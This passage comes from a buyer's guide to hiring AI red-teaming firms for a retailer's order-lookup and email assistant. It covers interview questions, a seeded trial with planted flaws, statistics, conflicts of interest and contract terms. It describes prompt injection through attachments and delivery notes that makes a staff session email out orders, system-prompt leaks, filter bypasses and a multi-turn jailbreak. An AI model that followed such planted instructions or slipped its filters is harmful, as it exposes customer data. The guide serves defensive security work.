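| What a supplier should be able to test | Long conversations, assumed characters, attacks on retrieval, repeated attempts | Tampering with tool calls, poisoned memory, messages between agents, a user's agent that gets an administrator's tool to run |
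| Suggested metrics | Rates of successful jailbreaks and filter bypasses, frequency of false answers, severity of leaks | Rates of mistaken and unsafe tool calls, coverage of MCP misuse, spread of contamination between agents |

The retailer's assistant looks up orders and sends email, so it belongs in the advanced column even though the retailer calls it a chatbot. A review by the German testing firm usd, *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026), raises the same objection that even a supposedly simple chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions in other systems. A buyer should therefore choose the column based on the data and systems the model can reach.

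OWASP's signs of a good tester include attacks over several turns that the supplier can reproduce, custom tests that find something new, and reports that connect a technical fault to its effect on the business. Its bad signs include stock jailbreaks passed off as original work, tests that check only the model's replies, and promises of complete coverage. A promise of complete coverage is the easiest bad sign to spot, and no honest tester can make one about prompt injection.

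OWASP also advises buyers to distrust scores that a supplier can't explain. Of its suggested metrics, the rate of unsafe tool calls is closest to what the retailer needs. The retailer should ask for it as two numbers: how often the model requested a forbidden action, and how often the application carried it out. In the retest of Ben's order, the model requested a forbidden action 13 times in 100, and the application never carried it out.

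In its review, usd finds the guide sound but rather general. It objects that OWASP gives automated tools too much prominence and neglects the websites, apps and servers around the model. The firm sells testing by experienced people, so it has an interest in the first objection. The second fits the retailer's case, since the worst flaw in the support assistant was a missing permission check.

Companies that sell these tests also help fund OWASP's guidance and write some of it. According to OWASP's *Become A Sponsor*, sponsors' money supports work including red teaming research, and sponsors get promotion such as a logo on the website. OWASP lists Akto and SPLX as sponsors, and both sell red teaming or automated testing. NeuralTrust (2026), another sponsor, helped write a separate OWASP manual on red teaming, whose appendix features an attack NeuralTrust developed. Not everyone involved works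 for a supplier. Jason Ross, who is listed on OWASP's *Red Teaming* page, tests AI systems for Salesforce.

People who do this work know what a poor test looks like, so the criteria are worth considering despite their involvement. But they may favour features that established suppliers already offer. For example, a software vendor can integrate with a developer's release tools more easily than two excellent testers working alone. The retailer should check whether any supplier on its shortlist contributed to the guide.

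A buyer should also be wary of a supplier that claims to "meet the OWASP criteria". The OWASP guide is a checklist for buyers, so the claim is usually the supplier's opinion of itself. Within about a month of the guide's release, the vendor Noma Security had published "Noma x OWASP: The Ultimate Red Team Playbook", which NHI Mgmt Group's *OWASP agentic AI red teaming raises the bar for AI security* summarises.

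### Ten questions for the interview

The retailer should interview the person who would do the test. A salesperson can sit in, but the tester should answer.

| Question | A strong answer | A weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| What would you attack first in our assistant? | Asks what each session can reach, then picks tickets read by staff | Recites a list of jailbreak types |
| How would you get text to the model without using the chat window? | Sends attachments, delivery notes and articles through access that a real attacker could have | Pastes a document into the chat |
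| A planted instruction has no effect. What do you do next? | Checks the logs to see whether it reached the model | Marks the attack as blocked |
| How do you know that an attack worked? | Looks for the email or the lookup, and has a person confirm serious cases | Relies on the tool's score |
| How many times do you run each attack? | Says it depends on the harm, and explains when to repeat an attack and when to write a new one | Gives a large total, such as 50,000 prompts |
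| Tell us about a flaw that your tools missed. | Describes how two faults combined, including the dead ends | Describes a famous published jailbreak |
| What would you leave untested in ten days? | Names particular gaps and offers to list them in the report | "Nothing" |
| Which of your findings turned out to be wrong? | Gives an example and says what the firm changed afterwards | Can't think of one |
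| Which outside services would receive our data? | Names them, with their settings and how long they keep data | "Everything is confidential" |
| How would you retest a fix to order lookup? | Makes direct calls, tries other paths and tries to get around the check | Sends the original prompt again |

A firm can prepare for most of these questions, so follow-up questions often matter more. Someone who did the work will usually remember an awkward detail, so if the tester describes a flaw that combined two faults, the retailer can ask what the log looked like, how long the work took and what the client's developers disputed.

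Two people from the retailer should score the answers separately before discussing them. They should give credit for "I don't know, but I'd find out by…", since nobody has tested every kind of assistant. An interview measures how well someone understands the method, which may not match how well they write attacks.

### Reading a redacted report

It is better for the retailer to ask for an anonymous list of the firm's last ten tests of language model applications than for a sample report, because the firm will send its best one. The list should give the type of application and the number of days for each test, so that the retailer can request the report on the application most like its own. The client whose application was tested may refuse permission, but a firm that can't supply any of the ten reports may not have done much of this work.

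A developer should pick one serious finding and check whether the report gives enough detail to reproduce it, as the strong version of the finding about Ben's order did. RockCyber's *AI Red Team Evaluation Methods* (2026) treats a screenshot of a misbehaving chatbot as a mere demonstration, because it shows only that one prompt worked once under unrecorded conditions.

The firm has to remove the client's name and any working attack text from a sample report. It has no good reason to remove the number of attempts, the path the text took or the list of untested areas. If those are missing, the retailer should ask whether the original report had them.

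The redaction shows how the firm treats confidential material. Black boxes drawn over text in a PDF sometimes leave the words underneath, where anyone can copy them, and the file's properties may still contain the client's name. A retailer that can identify the client this way should expect the firm to be just as careless with the retailer's report.

### Research, references and the people who will do the work

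Published research is useful evidence if someone outside the firm has confirmed it. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak and issued an advisory, so a buyer doesn't have to rely on Aim Security's claim alone that the attack worked. The retailer should look for the affected company's notice about any flaw a bidder cites, then check who is credited with finding the flaw and whether that person still works for the bidder.

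It should also check what kind of attack the research describes. NeuralTrust's contribution to the OWASP manual, called Echo Chamber, is a jailbreak that gradually weakens a model's safeguards over a conversation by getting the model to refer back to its own replies. That is evidence of skill with long conversations, but not with planting instructions in a receipt. NeuralTrust helped write the manual, so the attack's inclusion isn't an independent endorsement.

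Many good testers publish little because their clients require secrecy, so a lack of published research shouldn't rule a firm out. A directory listing shouldn't count for much either. OWASP (2026), for example, used an online form to invite suppliers to nominate themselves for its catalogue of red teaming products.

The firm also chooses its references, so the retailer should specify what it wants: one client with an assistant that uses tools, and one whose test finished at least a year ago. It should ask to speak to a developer who had to fix the findings as well as the manager who signed the contract. The most useful questions have factual answers:

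- Did the people you were promised do the work?
- Which findings were wrong, and how did the firm respond?
- Did anyone later find a flaw that the test should have caught?
- What did you have to chase the firm for?

References from clients are better evidence of how a firm behaves than of how many flaws it finds. A client whose testers missed a flaw may not know about it, and so will honestly report that the test was excellent.

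The bid should list the testers by name and the number of days each will spend on attacks, management and writing. According to the NCSC, tests under the CHECK scheme have one team leader who is accountable for the work and can be contacted throughout it. The retailer can ask for the same. It also needs to know about any subcontractors, since a firm that interviews well might hand the work to people the retailer has never met.

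### A paid trial with 12 planted flaws

A *seeded application* is a practice target with known flaws planted in it, used to measure what a tester finds. The retailer already has an isolated copy of its assistant, so a developer can plant 12 flaws in a second copy. Public practice targets are cheaper, but some testers will know them already. OWASP (2026) chose one called FinBot for a live contest in March. Another, by cloudstreet-dev, is a deliberately vulnerable support assistant. It would be a convenient base, but it comes with a book that lists which attack scripts to run, so the retailer would have to plant its own flaws.

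Before the trial, someone who isn't bidding attacks each planted flaw to confirm that it works and records how often the attack succeeds. Each firm then gets a fresh copy, three paid days, and the same access to code and logs. The firms don't learn how many flaws there are.

The retailer decides in advance what counts as finding each flaw. "Prompt injection is possible" shouldn't count for any of them; the report has to identify the attack's path and effect. Two findings that describe one flaw count once. Someone removes the firms' names before marking starts.

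Suppose the results are as follows:

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported | 15 | 7 |
| Planted flaws found | 9 | 7 |
| Real flaws that nobody planted | 1 | 0 |
| False findings | 5 | 0 |
| Recall | 9 ÷ 12 = 75% | 7 ÷ 12 = 58% |
| Precision | 10 ÷ 15 = 67% | 7 ÷ 7 = 100% |

*Recall* is the share of the planted flaws that a firm found, and *precision* is the share of its findings that were real. Firm A's new flaw counts towards precision but not recall, because nobody knows how many other unplanted flaws there are. If the retailer had marked every finding outside its list as false, A's precision would have dropped to 60%, and the retailer would have dismissed a flaw that the live assistant may share.

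#### Whether nine is better than seven

Both firms found four of the flaws, A alone found another five, and B alone found the remaining three. By McNemar's test, a split at least as uneven as five to three would happen 73% of the time if the firms were equally good. The trial gives almost no reason to think A finds more flaws than B.

A trial this small can detect only a very large difference. Even if one firm found five flaws that the other missed, and missed none that the other found, chance would produce such a one-sided result 6% of the time. The result would have to be six to none (3%) to pass the usual 5% test. If A and B went on finding and missing flaws in the same proportions, the retailer would need almost 190 planted flaws, more than anyone will build, to have a four in five chance of showing that A finds more.

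The difference in precision is only a little more convincing. Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 13% that chance alone would divide five false findings between the reports at least this unevenly. B's seven correct findings are also too few to rule out a false-finding rate as high as 35% in a longer test.

#### Which flaws each firm missed

The retailer can learn more from the individual flaws than from the totals:

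| Planted flaw | Harm | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In chat, order lookup returns other customers' orders | Customer data | Found | Found |
| An instruction in an attachment makes a staff session email out an order | Customer data | Missed | Found |
| An instruction in a delivery note does the same | Customer data | Missed | Found |
| The ticket screen loads images from any address | Customer data | Found | Found |
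| Customers' searches return staff-only articles | Internal information | Found | Found |
| The system prompt contains confidential discount rules | Internal information | Found | Missed |
| The email tool sends messages without the required approval | Unauthorised action | Found | Found |
| A long chat ends in a false promise of a refund | False answer | Found | Missed |
| A disguised request gets past the chat filter | False answer | Found | Missed |
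| A deleted help article stays in the search index | False answer | Missed | Found |
| Nothing limits the number of tool calls per ticket | Overuse | Found | Missed |
| Nothing limits the number of messages per customer | Overuse | Found | Missed |

B found all four flaws that expose customers' orders, while A missed two of them. To exploit either of those two, an attacker only has to put text where a staff session will read it. Together they could cost the retailer more than all five flaws that B missed. A buyer who only counted findings would have chosen A, which had 15 to B's 7.

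Two misses could still be bad luck. If an attack through the attachment flaw succeeds in 14% of runs, as the planted receipt did, a firm that tried it three times would miss the flaw 64% of the time. If A's logs show that it planted instructions in several attachments and gave up too early, it needs to repeat its attacks more often. If they show that it never sent an attachment, it would probably leave the same gap in the real test.

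The logs can also show the cause of the false findings. Perhaps A reported three "leaked" prompts that the model had made up, and reported two emails as sent that never reached the captured mailbox. In both cases, A believed the model's reply. If a developer needs half a day to disprove each finding, these five take up two and a half days.

For this assistant, B looks like the better choice, provided the retailer adds chat and overuse to its instructions. A company whose chatbot only answers questions from public help pages might reasonably prefer A. The trial makes both firms look slightly better than they are, because the testers knew there was something to find.

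### Conflicts of interest

Some testing firms also sell a filter that blocks prompt injection. Such a firm has a reason to focus on attacks its filter stops and to recommend the filter as the fix. In Milliman's *Securing AI agents*, for example, DeepKeep, which sells both red teaming and runtime protection, attacked an agent that Milliman had built. Selling both doesn't make its findings wrong, and building a filter may teach a firm a lot about attacks. But if such a firm tells the retailer to buy its filter instead of restricting order lookup, the retailer should get a second opinion.

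A firm's interests can also change during a contract if another company buys it. In March 2026, OWASP listed five former sponsors that larger security companies had bought, including SPLX, which Zscaler bought, and Lakera, which Check Point bought. The contract should require the firm to disclose any new owner, and should let the retailer end the contract if that owner sells a product the firm might recommend after the test.

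Other conflicts of interest are easier to miss. The company that built the assistant shouldn't be the only one to test it. Paying a tester for each finding rewards padding the report, and a firm that hopes for next year's contract may be tempted to soften a bad one. The retailer can have a conflict too, if the manager who chooses the tester gets a bonus for launching on time. In that case, someone else should receive the report first.

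The retailer should ask each bidder for a written list of the products it sells, the commissions it receives and its work for the companies that supply the assistant's parts. Most firms will have something to declare. If a firm has a serious conflict of interest but is otherwise the best bidder, the retailer can hire it and have a different firm do the retest.

### The retailer's data and the tester's models

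According to Help Net Security, OWASP expects suppliers to give specific answers on how long they keep data, who can see it, how they separate one client's prompts from another's, and whether outside model providers receive any of it. The question about outside providers is easy to overlook, because the tester may use one model to write attacks and another to judge the results, and both could receive the retailer's system prompt and extracts from its help articles.

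A tester's promise to delete everything after 90 days does little to protect the data if the model provider keeps its own copy for longer. The contract should therefore name each outside service, the type of account, how long the service keeps data and whether it may train on that data. The tester should need the retailer's consent to change services.

The firm could run its attacking model on its own computers or on the retailer's. NHI Mgmt Group, drawing on Noma's announcement, recommends testing within the same secure environment as the live system, so that sensitive data doesn't leave it. The retailer could do this by keeping the test copy in its own cloud account. But a model the firm can run itself may write weaker attacks than the best commercial models. Since the test data is synthetic, the retailer might let the firm use an outside service to write attacks, but forbid using it for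 anything that contains source code or access keys.

A firm that attacks with an outside provider's model also risks losing access to it during the test. RockCyber cites research in which model providers suspended the accounts of good-faith testers without warning or appeal. If the provider blocks the firm's account on the third day, the attacking model stops, but the retailer still pays for the tester. The firm should say whether it has the provider's permission and what it will use if the account is blocked.

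The retailer also has to decide what happens to the attacks that work. A firm will reasonably want to reuse a technique it has discovered, but it shouldn't keep file A-07 or add the retailer's prompts to a library it uses for other clients. A public body's report may also go to the NCSC, because CHECK firms have to submit their reports on most government systems. The NCSC uses them to check the firms' work and follow trends.

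### Price and effort

Two quotes can look similar and buy very different amounts of work. Suppose the firms quote as follows, at invented prices:

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Total price | £12,000 | £13,500 |
| Days charged | 10 | 9 |
| Automated testing | 4 days | 1 day |
| Attacks by hand and direct calls | 3 days | 6 days |
| Management and writing | 3 days | 2 days |
| Price per day of work by hand | £4,000 | £2,250 |

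A is cheaper in total and per day, but B provides twice as much of the work only a person can do. The retailer should ask A why a scanner that can run overnight takes four paid days. A may have a good answer, such as the time needed to connect the scanner to the ticket system and the captured mailbox.

A very low price usually means the bid leaves something out. The NCSC tells buyers to agree a realistic amount of time for a thorough test, and two days isn't realistic for 26 cells. A high price doesn't guarantee more manual attacks, so every bid should break down its days in the same way.

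### What to put in the contract

The retailer should agree the price of the retest before signing, because it will have little bargaining power once the firm has found something serious. The contract should state that the price covers all three rounds of retesting, not just a repeat of the original attack. It should also allow enough time for the developers to fix what the firm finds, since a free retest that expires after 30 days is no use if they need 60 days to change order lookup.

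Raw logs let the retailer recount the results, check that planted text reached the model, and give next year's tester a starting point. They should cover every attempt, including failures, with the full input, the reply, the tool calls, the version, the time and the judge's decision. If a firm objects that its collection of attacks is a trade secret, it could hand over the full text of every attack that worked or nearly worked, and only the class, path and result of the others. The retailer would have the right to inspect the rest on the firm's premises.

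RockCyber recommends deciding before the test which results will block a release, since a company that waits until it has seen the findings will adjust the threshold to meet its launch date. The retailer can attach that decision to the contract. Other terms worth including are:

- the named testers, and the retailer's right to approve a replacement
- a phone call on the same day about any flaw that exposes real customers
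- the right to show the report to auditors, insurers and another testing firm
- a date for deleting data, with written confirmation that covers outside services
- removal of everything the testers planted

The NCSC advises buyers to verify the clean-up themselves. Text planted to test an assistant can survive in the search index, a cache, old tickets or stored memories after the test accounts are deleted, and an employee might trigger it months later. The retailer can search all of these places for the testers' markers.

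### Checks during the test

On the first day, the retailer should ask the tester to show that a harmless marker placed in an attachment reaches the model's input. This check can reveal a problem with the test before the report arrives.

By the third day, the tester should be able to show the grid of paths and harms with a count of attempts in each cell. Someone from the retailer can then pick ten at random from all the attempts, including failed ones, and follow each through the logs. If a fifth of all attempts never reached the model, a sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one of those.

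The model provider's bill is another check. Suppose the tester reports that an AI attacker made 8,000 attempts overnight, which should have used roughly 144 million input tokens. If the account shows 10 million, most of the attempts probably stopped before the assistant read the ticket. Someone should find out why while there is still time to run them again.

At the halfway point, the retailer and the tester should use the near misses to decide how to spend the remaining days. An attack that got as far as requesting the wrong order deserves more time than a sixth class of attack on the chat window. The retailer should also check that the named people are doing the work, for example by joining them on a short daily call.

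The client should otherwise leave the testers alone. If the developers fix the prompt on the fourth day, attempts before and after the change test different versions of the assistant. The developers must immediately fix any flaw in the live system that threatens real customers, but they can usually leave the test copy unchanged until testing ends.

### A lighter version for a small buyer

At the prices above, three trial days with each firm would cost £8,100, not counting the work of planting flaws. That might make sense for a large retailer that plans to use the winner for several years, but not for a shop with a £5,000 budget.

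A small buyer can choose two firms from a public register and spend an hour with a tester from each. The best questions for a short interview are how the tester would reach the model without using the chat window, what they do when a planted instruction has no effect, what they would leave untested, and which outside services would get the data. The buyer can then read one sample report and call one reference.

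The contract can start with one paid day of testing on the buyer's own assistant, instead of a separate trial, with the right to stop afterwards. The tester spends the day calling the tools directly and sending a marker through one document. The buyer sees how the tester works and explains a finding, and gets useful results even if the contract ends there. If the tester only types jailbreaks into the chat window, the buyer has lost one day's fee and can call the other firm.

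Before paying for even that day, a small shop should ask whether its assistant needs to send email or open orders. Switching off a tool that few customers use costs nothing and gives the tester less to attack.
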